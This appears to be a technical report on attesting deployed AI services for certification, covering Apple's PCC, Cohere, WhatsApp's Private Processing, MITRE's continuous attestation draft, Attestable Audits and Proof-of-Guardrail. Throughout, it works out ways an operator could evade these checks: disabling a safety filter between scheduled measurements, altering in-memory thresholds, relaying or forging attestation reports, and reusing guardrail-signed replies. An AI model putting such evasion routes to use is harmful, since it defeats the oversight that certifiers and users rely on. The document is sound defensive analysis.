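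| | AMD servers | Intel servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the main processor's evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| What shows that the evidence is recent | The proxy's own random number | The token's short lifetime |
| Who checks the graphics processor | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service |
| Where the approved measurements come from | Signed releases published by Cohere | The same releases, registered with Intel |

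The Intel route is easier for an authority with few technical staff, because it only has to check a signature. However, it has to trust Intel as both the maker of the chip and the appraiser of the chip's evidence. Intel offers further proof that its appraisal service ran unmodified code, but that proof also comes from Intel hardware. The AMD route would be better for an authority that wanted to reach its own verdict.

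With either route, the approved measurements still come from Cohere. Cohere says that its software is open source and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements. This is an advantage over Apple, whose software outsiders have to reverse-engineer. Some firmware from the chip makers and the cloud company remains closed. This matters on Cohere's AMD servers, which run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because Azure supplies their TPM as software. AMD's hardware measures the firmware that runs the TPM, so the proxy can tell whether that firmware is an approved version. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that outsiders cannot audit closed components of this kind.

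Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the software image, the model or the configuration changes the measurements. If so, the vault's measurements cover more of a typical kernel than Apple commits to covering. But the detailed lists in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* include the firmware, the operating system, the inference software and its configuration, but not the weights. The weights may well be part of a measured disk image, but a certifier should ask Cohere which measurement covers them, then change one weight file and confirm that the proxy refuses the connection.

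Every answer from a vault comes with a certificate that the customer can keep. The certificate identifies the environment that served the answer, and is close to proof that it came from that environment.

### Why the graphics processor needs its own report

The evidence so far mainly concerns the server's central processor, but most of a language model's computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar accelerator. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the prompts, the weights and the model's intermediate results all pass through the GPU's memory. If only the central processor is attested, its report can show no faults while a GPU in debugging mode exposes all this data. The accuracy of the answers also matters to a certifier, and altered GPU firmware could change the calculations even if every file on the server is the assessed one.

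In Apple's own servers the processor and the GPU are on one chip, but in most AI servers they are separate devices, often from different companies. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes how to join the two. Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them, runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. As the protected virtual machine starts, it requests a signed report from the GPU and compares the report with reference values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down.

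The user's phone can therefore check the GPU indirectly. The main processor's report shows that the virtual machine started from software that does not run with an unverified GPU, so if that software works as designed, the GPU must have passed verification. Cohere's proxy instead has the GPU's measurements checked as part of its own appraisal.

Not every AI chip supports attestation. NVIDIA's general support begins with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a data centre with only older NVIDIA chips cannot provide the same evidence. For accelerators without built-in support, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a substitute in which hardware restrictions allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator. They warn that the method is not fully secure, partly because data travels between the TEE and the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator also provides no signed statement about its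 firmware.

Even Hopper's protection has a gap when a large model needs several GPUs, because according to Meta the direct links between Hopper GPUs are not encrypted. Someone with physical access and the right equipment could in principle intercept the data, though Meta says no such equipment is on sale. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, supports encrypted links, and NVIDIA says that PCC uses Blackwell chips in Google's data centres. Google has a comparable service, which its *Private AI Compute* describes as running on Google's TPU chips with remote attestation. As in Apple's original design, the same company makes the accelerator, the model and the service.

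### What auditors found outside WhatsApp's measurement

Meta commissioned outside audits of Private Processing before launching it. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that the security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one audit and found the design strong on privacy but dependent on several critical components. Another firm, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems, eight of them severe. For a certifier, the most useful findings in the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) are the problems that would have left the attestation report looking correct.

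Two of these concerned data that the measurement left out. The system read some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, and a malicious insider could have used them to make the server run extra code. The measurement also omitted the description of the machine's hardware that the host computer supplies to the virtual machine. A false description could have given the host access to protected memory. In either case, the phone would have received a valid report from a compromised server.

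Two other problems concerned the report itself. The phone accepted the server's own statement of which security patches its firmware had, so old firmware with known vulnerabilities could have passed as patched. The report also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have replayed its report indefinitely from a fake server.

Meta fixed all four. Phones now check the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD, and each report contains a random value from the phone's own connection. A new start-up program verifies the hardware description, so tampering with the description changes the measurement. Before launch, Meta resolved 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left the other eight, all minor, unresolved and gave its reasons for each.

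Meta fixed the settings problem differently, in a way that might not satisfy a certifier. The settings can still vary, but the server now restricts what they may contain and rejects those known to be dangerous. This is a sensible way to stop an insider from loading malicious code. It would not necessarily stop an operator from changing, for example, the threshold at which a safety filter blocks a message, because a check for dangerous settings would not flag a number such as 0.9. If the certificate depends on that threshold, the measurement has to include it.

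Engineers on a well-funded project made these errors even though they knew that auditors would examine their work, and Trail of Bits expects other services to repeat them. A certifier should therefore test an attestation system by trying to make it pass when it shouldn't, for instance by altering each part of the kernel in turn and checking that the client refuses to connect.

The services now differ mainly in how they treat the weights and in whether outsiders can rebuild the software:

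| Service | Model weights | Can outsiders rebuild the server software? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | Protected against tampering; Apple's launch account does not say that the report identifies them | No |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere says that changing the model changes the measurements | Yes, according to Cohere, apart from some firmware |
| Meta's Private Processing | Covered by the public log of approved files | Not fully at the time of the audit |
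| Tinfoil | A hash of the weights is in the measurement | Anyone can recompute the hash for a public model |

### Requests that go to other machines

An operator could declare 400 servers to an authority, return perfect reports from all 400, and have another 600 that it never mentioned. An attestation report describes only the machine that produced it, so the reports wouldn't reveal a machine that nobody challenged. Even a complete list of servers wouldn't show how much of the traffic attestation covers, since the 400 attested servers could be handling 90 percent of the requests or 5 percent.

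A client that checks attestation evidence solves this without a list. It needs evidence only from the machine it is about to use, and it encrypts the request so that no other machine can read it. Undeclared servers cannot answer that client's requests, however many the operator owns. Coverage then depends on which clients enforce the check. If they all do, every request goes to an attested machine. If only the phone app does, and 70 percent of requests come through the app, the authority can vouch for those 70 percent and has no evidence about the rest.

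In Meta's Private Processing, the phone checks only the server it connects to, but that server coordinates several models that may run on other servers. The phone could not detect it if the first server passed messages to an unattested machine, so Meta also uses attested connections between the servers. A certifier would have to confirm from the first server's code that it always requires these connections, which applies the "always invoked" requirement from the early security kernels to a network.

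A certificate for "Apple Intelligence" based on PCC would also not cover features that run on the phone itself, such as proofreading, which uses the phone's smaller model.

Someone who uses a chatbot in an ordinary web browser has no checking client, because the browser confirms the name of the website but not what software runs behind it. When Apple launched PCC, it said that devices and browsers had no widely deployed way to confirm that a cloud service was running unmodified software. The operator could put checking code in the web page, but it could also send some visitors a version without that code.

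Cohere's web dashboard shows a green shield beside each attested model, but Cohere warns that nothing ties the details it displays to the customer's actual connection.

A regulator without a checking client is in the same position as the web user, though it may have better evidence. Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing*, a page for security researchers, says that researchers can query deployed servers and verify which build those servers run. The results still describe only the servers that reply. A regulator that installs a checking client can be sure about its own requests, but whether other people's requests are checked depends on the software those people use.

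The regulator's best course is probably to inspect the client. Anyone can download and hash a phone app, so this part of the problem is as manageable as checking a slot machine. The regulator would assess the app, confirm that it refuses unapproved servers, and check that the public is getting the same app. Apple's devices also let users see records of the server software that handled their requests, and WhatsApp provides similar reports. With volunteers' permission, a regulator could collect these records and compare them with the public log. The records could not prove that approved software handled every request, but one record of an unapproved release would be strong evidence of a failure.

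### Adapting these services for a certifier

All these services were built to protect data. Apple would have kept its promise to PCC users even if a new release gave worse medical answers or dropped a safety filter, as long as nobody else could read their requests. A certifier needs the same mechanisms to enforce a different rule.

The largest change is in who decides which releases are acceptable. Apple's phones accept any release that Apple has approved and logged, and Cohere's proxy accepts any that matches Cohere's published policy. For a certificate to affect which releases are accepted, the client would also have to require the authority's signature. This would be a small technical change, since the client already checks signatures and compares measurements. The commercial effect would be large, because the authority could then delay a release, including an urgent security patch.

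The authority would also need the software before phones start accepting it, whereas Apple allows itself up to 90 days afterwards to release it. The authority would need a way to withdraw approval too. A transparency log is deliberately permanent, so it cannot serve as the list of currently approved versions. Meta's design includes expiry and revocation for logged software, and a certifier could use the same mechanism.

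The measurement would have to cover the whole kernel. A separate value for each part would be preferable, because the authority could then approve a new filter list in a day without reassessing the weights. The system would also need safeguards against physical access to the machines and changes made after start-up.

PCC makes requests anonymous to protect users' privacy, and this would help a certifier without any changes. The relay hides where a request comes from and the credentials don't reveal who sent it, so Apple's load balancer should be unable to single out an inspector for special treatment. The server does see the text of the request, but any code that looked for an inspector's questions would have to be in a logged release, where researchers could find it.

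## MITRE's continuous attestation framework: changes after start-up

Reports from attested services mostly describe what a server loaded at start-up, even when the signature is new. If an attacker takes over the operating system half an hour later, any report made after that will still contain the original measurements and show no sign of the attack.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a system repeatedly while it runs. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published the framework in May 2026 as a public review draft, version 0.9.6, so details may change. Two companies that sell related products, Fr0ntierX and Invary, co-wrote it. Invary makes sensor software that checks a running operating system, which the draft calls for. The draft endorses no product, but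 both companies stand to gain if customers demand continuous checks.

Thomas and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the draft, state the main limit of any such scheme in their email gateway paper: attestation "discloses rather than defeats" attacks. If an operator deletes a safety filter, attestation can at best alert the authority soon afterwards. Some of the harm may also outlast the change. In Thomas and colleagues' example, a secret leaked during a brief intrusion stays leaked after the intruder has repaired the system. An AI service can't take back the answers it gave while its filter was missing, so it matters how quickly the authority finds out.

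### What the framework measures

Spina and colleagues divide the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | What the system checks | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The processor, its firmware and any GPUs | Mainly at start-up | Pass or fail |
| Image | The operating system, application packages, model files and filter settings | At start-up and when a packaged application starts or stops | Pass or fail |
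| Runtime | The operating system's internal tables, new programs and network connections | Every 60 seconds by default | Pass, alert or fail |

The framework's new part is its runtime layer, which hashes the table that routes programs' requests to the right part of the operating system and compares the result with the value from start-up. It also checks loaded modules, each new program and each outgoing connection against lists of what the operator expects. An alert does not revoke trust in the machine, so that operators can refine those lists before enforcing them.

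Most of these checks re-examine the operating system and provide little evidence about the AI kernel. Because model files can exceed 100 gigabytes, Spina and colleagues avoid hashing them at start-up and rely on authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted file. Successful decryption shows that the file hasn't changed since it was encrypted, but whoever holds the key could have encrypted a different model. A certifier would therefore need to compare the hash that the draft recommends recording at decryption with its own hash of the assessed model.

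The system hashes the files that contain system prompts and filter rules as it loads them, but none of the runtime checks covers the copy in memory after that. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors would miss an attacker who changes only data, for instance by switching a user's record to "administrator". A safety filter's blocking threshold is also data, so an intruder who raised it in memory would weaken the filter while every layer still reported a pass.

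Thomas and colleagues' partial remedy is to start a new process for each message, so that a corrupted process cannot affect the next message. A small filter could work this way and reread its measured settings each time, but a large model takes far too long to load for each message.

An attacker can also redirect parts of the operating system without altering the tables that the basic checks hash. The draft requires suppliers who don't look for this to disclose that they don't. File hashes may also miss code in languages such as Python, which many AI services use, if a program fetches or generates the code while running.

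The appraiser, the program that compares measurements with reference values, runs inside the protected environment or right beside it. This keeps private data from leaving and avoids sending gigabytes of memory contents every minute, but the authority receives only a signed verdict, without the measurements behind it. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured appraiser could sign false passes, and recommend measuring its settings too. They also let the platform's supplier set some reference values that the customer cannot override. A certification authority could use the same mechanism to set the values for the AI kernel, so that the operator could not approve its own changes.

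### Fresh verdicts and the lying publisher

Another program, the publisher, sends the verdicts to whoever relies on them, which in certification would be the authority. Each message is timed, signed and numbered in increasing order, and the authority rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it saw. The authority can also ask for the current status and include a random number that the reply must repeat. If the machine restarts, the numbering starts again, and the authority can no longer rely on earlier verdicts and has to wait for a complete new check.

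A compromised publisher might hide failures or resend old passes, which Spina and colleagues call the "lying publisher problem". It cannot forge the underlying evidence, because it doesn't have the TEE's signing keys. But the publisher signs each message, including the pass or fail status, with its own key. An authority that checked only this signature could accept a false pass, so it also needs to check the evidence signed by the TEE.

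A publisher could also withhold results. The draft tells recipients to treat a machine as untrusted if they receive no results for a set time, and recommends setting that time to twice the interval between checks. With a check every minute, a publisher could hold back one failure and send a pass a minute later without exceeding the limit.

A public transparency log of the verdicts should expose this, because anyone could compare the log with what the publisher sent. Spina and colleagues think a discrepancy would prove "publicly and irrefutably" that the publisher lied, but they don't specify who writes to the log. If the publisher does, it can leave the same failure out of both records. Having the appraiser write to the log directly would be safer, but someone would still have to compare the two records.

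Under the draft, a key service releases the software's keys only after the system passes attestation, and revokes them if it later fails. Revocation is meant to leave the software unable to do anything useful, but it may not stop an AI model quickly, because a server that has already decrypted the weights into memory can keep answering without the key. Client software that refuses to connect to a server that has failed attestation would take effect sooner.

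### How long a temporary change can go unseen

If the system takes an instantaneous measurement every T minutes, an operator can run it without a filter for almost T minutes undetected by removing the filter just after one measurement and restoring it just before the next. Researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Even without tampering, the latest measurement is T/2 minutes old on average, as Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017) calculated in *ERASMUS* for small devices that measure themselves on a schedule.

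Now suppose a change lasts D minutes. If it starts at a moment unrelated to a fixed schedule, and D is less than T, the chance that no measurement catches it is

1 − D/T

If the checks instead come at random, equally likely at every moment and averaging one every T minutes, the chance is

e^(−D/T)

With an average of one check every ten minutes, the chances of escaping detection are:

| Length of the change | Fixed times, which the operator knows and exploits | Fixed times, change starts at a random moment | Random times |
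|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 50% | 61% |
| 9 minutes | 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 minutes | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Checks at fixed times are better at catching accidents because they are never more than ten minutes apart, but checks at random times are much better against someone who knows the schedule. An operator who removes the filter for five minutes a day can avoid fixed checks indefinitely, but has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding random checks for ten days.

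Frequent checks alone don't solve this. If an operator can switch the filter off and on instantly and knows that the system measures on the minute, it can leave the filter off for most of every minute. Spina and colleagues don't ask for random check times, but they do recommend that recipients be able to demand an immediate check, so an authority could check at random times itself.

Those extra checks help only if the operator can't react to them. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) points out that malicious software can erase itself when it detects a request, even without knowing the schedule. Thomas and colleagues exclude an attacker this fast from their analysis. That assumption is reasonable for an operator that has to reload hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but much less so for one that only has to change a setting.

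Carpent and colleagues suggest generating the check times inside the device from a secret key and hiding the timer from other software. They also allow a minimum and a maximum gap between checks. The minimum should be short, because if gaps vary from five to fifteen minutes, anyone who notices a check knows there won't be another for at least five minutes.

A better approach is to record when memory last changed. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon designed hardware that records the time of the last change to a device's program memory and includes it in the attestation report. Software cannot edit this record, so the report reveals a change even if someone reverses it a second later. They built the hardware for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of memory, where constant checking is impractical. In their example, checking often enough to catch a malicious program that needs a million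 processor cycles would leave less than 22 percent of the processor's time for useful work.

Servers have a partial equivalent: Linux can keep a log of the program files it loads, and the framework includes this log in its runtime evidence. If an operator runs an unapproved program for ten seconds, the entry is still in the log at the next check, provided the operating system was intact when it wrote the entry and the hardware protects the log from later edits. Changing a value in memory leaves no such entry, so a certifier should prefer designs in which changing part of the kernel requires loading a new file.

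Frequent checks can slow a server only slightly. When Thomas and colleagues checked their email gateway every 15 seconds, it processed 1.3 percent fewer messages over ten minutes. Each check took about five and a half seconds, nearly all of it spent on the operating system. They ran the test on a four-core desktop computer. A server with eight GPUs would have more to report, because the draft requires a separate report from each GPU. Under the draft, the whole machine fails if one GPU fails.

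False alarms could limit how often servers can be checked sooner than computing load does. A fleet of 400 servers, each checked every minute, produces 576,000 verdicts a day. If one verdict in a million is a false failure, one healthy server somewhere in the fleet loses its approval roughly every other day. Each false failure could mean replacing that server's software completely, which Spina and colleagues recommend instead of repairing a failed machine.

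Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a developer of attested services, recommends requesting a new attestation report for every operation. His service, which issues digital certificates, requests one each time it signs a certificate. This ties each report to a specific operation, although the measurement in the report may still date from start-up.

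### Tying a report to a connection

A dishonest operator could keep one genuine server and forward its reports from another machine that handles users' requests. To prevent this relay attack, the framework requires each report to include a value derived from the public key that secures the user's connection. The user's software checks that value against the key it is using and disconnects if they don't match.

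Many large services break this link without malicious intent by ending the user's encrypted connection at a load balancer or security filter in front of their servers. The user then sees the intermediary's key, which can't match the one in the server's report. Spina and colleagues expect this to affect most real deployments.

The simplest fix is an intermediary that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, but it then can't route requests by their content. Alternatively, the user's software and the server can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. The operator can also attest the intermediary, but users then have to trust it to behave correctly.

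A smaller problem is that a returning user's software may resume an earlier encrypted session to save time, and so rely on that session's report, however old it is. The draft suggests making such sessions expire within one check interval, or having the user's software request the server's current status before it sends anything.

### When the operator owns the hardware

Spina and colleagues place several risks out of scope. The framework does not keep a service available, protect against unknown flaws that leak data through shared processors, or fix bugs in the software it measures. They also exclude physical attacks on chips, which they leave to the cloud provider's site security. Relying on the provider makes sense for a customer worried about intruders, but it doesn't help an authority worried about the provider itself.

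According to SC Media, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to servers with current chips could obtain the keys that sign attestation reports and use them to forge reports. A forged report can contain any measurement and any connection key, so neither more frequent checks nor connection binding would expose it.

The chip makers don't claim to prevent this. AMD states in its security notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its server protection. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. NVIDIA's protection has the same limit, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against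 the most capable states.

Both companies design these products to resist software attacks by a dishonest administrator. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* records released or scheduled fixes for a flaw that let someone with administrative privileges interfere with protected software on some recent processors. AMD sometimes also fixes flaws outside its threat model, though an authority can't count on this. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that requires physical access.

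These chips are therefore meant to resist adversaries such as a cloud customer with no access to the building, but not an AI company that runs a model in its own data centre, because that company can open the servers at any time.

### Revoking keys

When a key leaks, the usual response is to revoke it, so that verifiers reject anything signed with it. This works well if the leak came from a fault in old firmware. The manufacturer issues new firmware, the chips get keys tied to the new version, and verifiers refuse reports from older versions. The framework already requires a minimum firmware version for this reason.

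Revocation works badly against an owner who has secretly extracted a key from a chip. The manufacturer can revoke that chip's key only if it learns which chip is affected, and the owner has no reason to tell anyone. Until then, reports forged with the key look genuine. Even after a revocation, the owner may be able to extract the key from another chip.

An authority can make a stolen key less useful by keeping its own register of approved chips, as Apple does for its servers in Google's data centres. An operator then can't buy a spare server, extract its key in private and use that key to vouch for unapproved machines. The operator would have to tamper with a registered server, which inspectors might visit.

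Short-lived credentials help with a different problem, the theft of a key held by software. Thomas and colleagues describe giving servers short-term certificates that they can renew only by passing another check. Spina and colleagues suggest a lifetime of no more than two or three check intervals, or about three minutes at the default setting. The short lifetime limits the damage from a brief intrusion, but an operator that can forge reports can renew its certificates indefinitely.

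### Inspecting data centres

As an example of strict physical control of an AI data centre, the standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for entrances that admit one person at a time, tamper protection for chips and inspection of components before installation. Only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not work there alone.

These rules are meant to protect an AI company from spies and disloyal staff. The company employs both of the people who enter the room, and its own chief security officer or site manager can approve the facility. A certifier would have to change these arrangements. For example, one of the two people could work for the authority, which could also apply the seals and keep the camera recordings.

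Visits alone have the same weakness as periodic measurements, because an operator could tamper with a server between visits. Seals and cameras are more useful because they record what happens in that time. Random sampling of servers is also less effective here than for finding a widespread fault. An operator might need only one extracted key to forge reports for many machines, and an inspector who opened 299 of 10,000 servers would have about a 3 percent chance of picking the one the key came from. Registering each chip and sealing every server would cost more but make tampering harder to hide.

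### Independent hosting

The authority could instead require the operator to run its model on machines that another company owns. The operator would then have only remote access, and the chips would protect against it as their makers intended. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that a trusted third party run the code, but here the TEE can keep the weights hidden from the host's ordinary software and administrators.

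The host still has physical access, so fraud is possible if the host cooperates with the operator. The host has less reason to cheat than the operator, but it may not be fully independent, since it could own shares in the operator or have the operator as its largest customer. An authority would need to examine those ties, restrict visits by the operator's staff and require the host to report any hardware work. The host would also need enough suitable machines, which could rule out this option for the largest models.

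### Whether to rely on TEEs against the operator

Unmitigated Risk argues that TEEs can't protect against an operator who owns the hardware. It cites an old Microsoft security maxim that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it is no longer your computer, and argues that companies have marketed cloud TEEs as if this rule didn't apply to them. It argues that attestation is better suited to devices the user holds, such as a security key, because the person relying on the evidence also controls the hardware.

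That objection is hard to answer when an AI company checks itself in its own building. The company has the machines, plenty of time and possibly a strong commercial motive to cheat. If it defeated the attestation, the authority could be worse off than with no attestation, because it might receive a steady supply of valid reports and stop looking for other evidence.

Most departures from an assessed version don't require physical tampering with a server. For example, an engineer deploys the wrong file, a manager approves a cheaper model at busy hours, or an intruder changes a setting. Attestation can expose many of these, and Unmitigated Risk accepts that cloud TEEs are useful against compromised software, rogue administrators and tampered builds. Without attestation, one employee at a dishonest company might swap a model with a single command and later call it a mistake. To forge attestation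 reports, the company would need people to tamper with hardware deliberately, and any of them could later become a witness.

A certifier should use TEEs even when the operator owns the machines, but should not rely on their reports to rule out deliberate fraud. The certifier can also compare the service's answers with those of its own copy of the model, so that an operator that forges a report must also make the substitute's answers pass this test. For a high-stakes certificate, independent hosting or sealed and registered hardware would be worth the expense. If the operator refuses both, the certificate should state that it assumes the operator has not tampered with its own servers.

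## Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting the test and the safety component

A genuine attestation report does not show how the loaded software scored on a safety test, or whether a loaded filter checked a particular answer before the user saw it. Researchers have proposed ways to attest both. Evidence about a safety component may show that the component was present on the machine, that it ran on a particular request, or that the system used its result. Each of these does not guarantee the next, because a server can load a filter without calling it, or call it and ignore the result.

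### Running the test inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits*, by four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, tackles a standoff between an AI provider and an auditor. The provider doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal test questions that the provider could train on. In the Cambridge design, both send their secrets to a TEE, which runs the test for them:

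1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys, and publishes an attestation report that covers the image and the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check this report. The provider then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test code and test data.
3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the TEE. The test produces a single overall score.
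4. The TEE hashes the model and the test materials, signs a statement that ties both hashes to the score, publishes it in a transparency log, and shuts down.

In an invented example, the statement records that model b7d2 gave 2.4 percent toxic answers on test 40fa. An outsider can check this result without learning the model's weights or the test's questions.

Attestable Audits describes the signed statement as covering the score, but its pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing step and publishes the score separately. A TEE that followed the pseudocode literally would sign a statement compatible with any score, so anyone building the system should include the score in what the TEE signs.

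The authority also has to recognise the test's hash. Otherwise a provider could find a friendly auditor with an easy test and get a genuine statement about that test. In the Cambridge design, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data beforehand.

### What the prototype cost

The researchers tried the design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves. Their enclave had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (real messages to chatbots, some meant to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model outside an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

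| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Attestable Audits gives the cost of its prototype as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to its own figures, that ratio is for ordinary processor cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. This is still affordable for a one-off test. Generating a million tokens would cost $58, though it would take more than six days on one machine. The prototype is far too slow to serve the public, because a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes.

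Most of the overhead comes from the lack of a GPU, and the researchers expect it to be perhaps fivefold with GPUs that support attestation. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes such a system, which attests evaluations on Intel processors with NVIDIA H100 GPUs and includes the GPU's own report in the evidence. It can also attest fine-tuning and quantization. Large datasets have to stay in untrusted storage outside the TEE, so the system uses a type of hash that can cover a dataset even when the TEE samples its items in random order.

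A signature shows that a score is authentic but doesn't make it more precise. The same compressed model scored 52.6, 51.4 and 48.6 percent on MMLU in three set-ups without a GPU, differences that *Attestable Audits* attributes to random sampling of the model's output. A provider could exploit this randomness by repeating an audit and advertising only the best result. The auditor has to encrypt its test afresh for each new TEE, so it knows how many runs there were and can prevent such selective reporting by insisting on a published statement for each one.

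The researchers also tested whether compression affects toxicity. Versions with two, four and eight bits per weight gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. They suggest the effect may be small, but with so few toxic answers, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Anyone who relies on the signed statement has to trust the TEE's supplier, in this case Amazon. Attestable Audits suggests running the same audit on TEEs from several suppliers, so that each reader can choose which supplier to trust. But a single broken TEE could then leak the weights or the test questions. Zero-knowledge proofs, which need no trusted hardware, are still orders of magnitude slower.

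### Using the audited hash at deployment

Suppose the provider attests nothing after the audit. The log correctly records that model b7d2 gave toxic answers 2.4 percent of the time, but the provider serves model c911 to the public. Nobody has forged anything, and the TEE that ran the test has shut down. Its statement would stay true whichever model the provider served, because it doesn't cover any server that users reach.

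*Attestable Audits* includes a deployment step to prevent this. A new TEE downloads the audit statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation report before it receives a model. When the provider loads its model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the result differs from the hash recorded in the audit, which serves as the reference value. A user who checks the TEE's report knows that the TEE will not answer with any other model, and each answer comes with a signed record that the user can keep. The paper suggests that after a crash, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records to prove in court that the model driving at the time had passed its audit.

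The researchers report figures only for the benchmark runs, so the overhead of this step under real traffic is unknown. Their published protocols omit protection against replayed messages, which they note a real system would need.

For a certification authority, the larger gap is that the audited hash covers only the model. The researchers tested Llama with their own short system prompts, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant. To cover a commercial service, the authority would also have to load that service's system prompt and filters into the TEE during the audit, and the deployment step would have to compare their hashes as well as the model's.

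### Proof-of-Guardrail

If the certificate rests on an audit of the whole model, every new version needs another audit. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest only the safety component. They consider a developer who runs an AI agent as a chatbot and says every reply passes through a well-known public filter, or guardrail. Users can't see whether it does, and the developer won't publish the agent to prove it.

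In their design, the developer places the guardrail inside a public "wrapper" program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, at start-up. The private agent loads afterwards, as data that the TEE does not measure. For each reply, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's message and r is the reply. The user works out the expected measurement from the wrapper's public source code, hashes the message and reply, and compares both values with the signed ones.

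The signature shows that the reply came from this wrapper. If the wrapper's code cannot return a reply without running the guardrail, the guardrail must have run. The evidence that it ran therefore depends partly on someone competent having read the code, and a certification authority is well suited to do that.

This arrangement suits a certificate that covers only a small enforcement program, because the developer could rewrite the agent every day without needing a new assessment.

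### How well it worked

Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on services such as Telegram. OpenClaw ran in a Nitro Enclave, while its underlying model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the TEE on OpenAI's ordinary hosted service. OpenClaw could reach the model only through a local program that applied the guardrail to all inputs, tool calls and outputs before passing them on.

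Proof-of-Guardrail tests two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki is a fact checker that picks out the claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence.

| | Llama Guard 3 | Loki |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe or false content it caught | 54% | 81% |
| Share of its warnings that were correct | 59% | 71% |
| Average time per check in the TEE | 0.55 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
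| Average time per check outside the TEE | 0.42 seconds | 16.0 seconds |

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe messages, but the replies would still have come with a valid report. Loki caught more but also marked 39 percent of the true content as false.

The agent took roughly 25 to 38 percent longer to write its answers in the TEE, but the times varied a lot between requests. Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. These delays would hardly bother someone chatting with a bot. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, although that was 18.5 times as much as the small server that OpenClaw would otherwise need.

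In 210 attempts, Jin and colleagues also changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report, or the reply itself. Verification failed every time, as it should. This shows that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly, but not whether an agent could get around the guardrail from inside the enclave.

### Gaps in the prototype

Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent each message to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting models, and received a verdict. The measurement therefore covers the code that calls the filter but not the filter's weights. If a hosting company served a cheaper model under the name "Llama Guard 3", every report would still be valid.

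Jin and colleagues point out that the wrapper can confirm it has reached the genuine service, and they leave users to decide whether to trust that service. But confirming who runs a service doesn't identify the model it runs. A certifier would do better to require the filter to run inside the TEE, with its weights in the measurement. On a Nitro Enclave that would probably be too slow, since the Cambridge researchers got only about two tokens per second from a model of the same size. Making it fast enough would take a TEE with a GPU, or a smaller filter.

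The Telegram demonstration has a different gap because the signed data includes the reply but not the user's message. The report proves that the guarded program wrote the reply, but not which question it answered. A developer could take a genuine "Yes, that is a sensible choice" from a conversation about a savings account and show it, with a valid report, to someone asking about a risky new investment.

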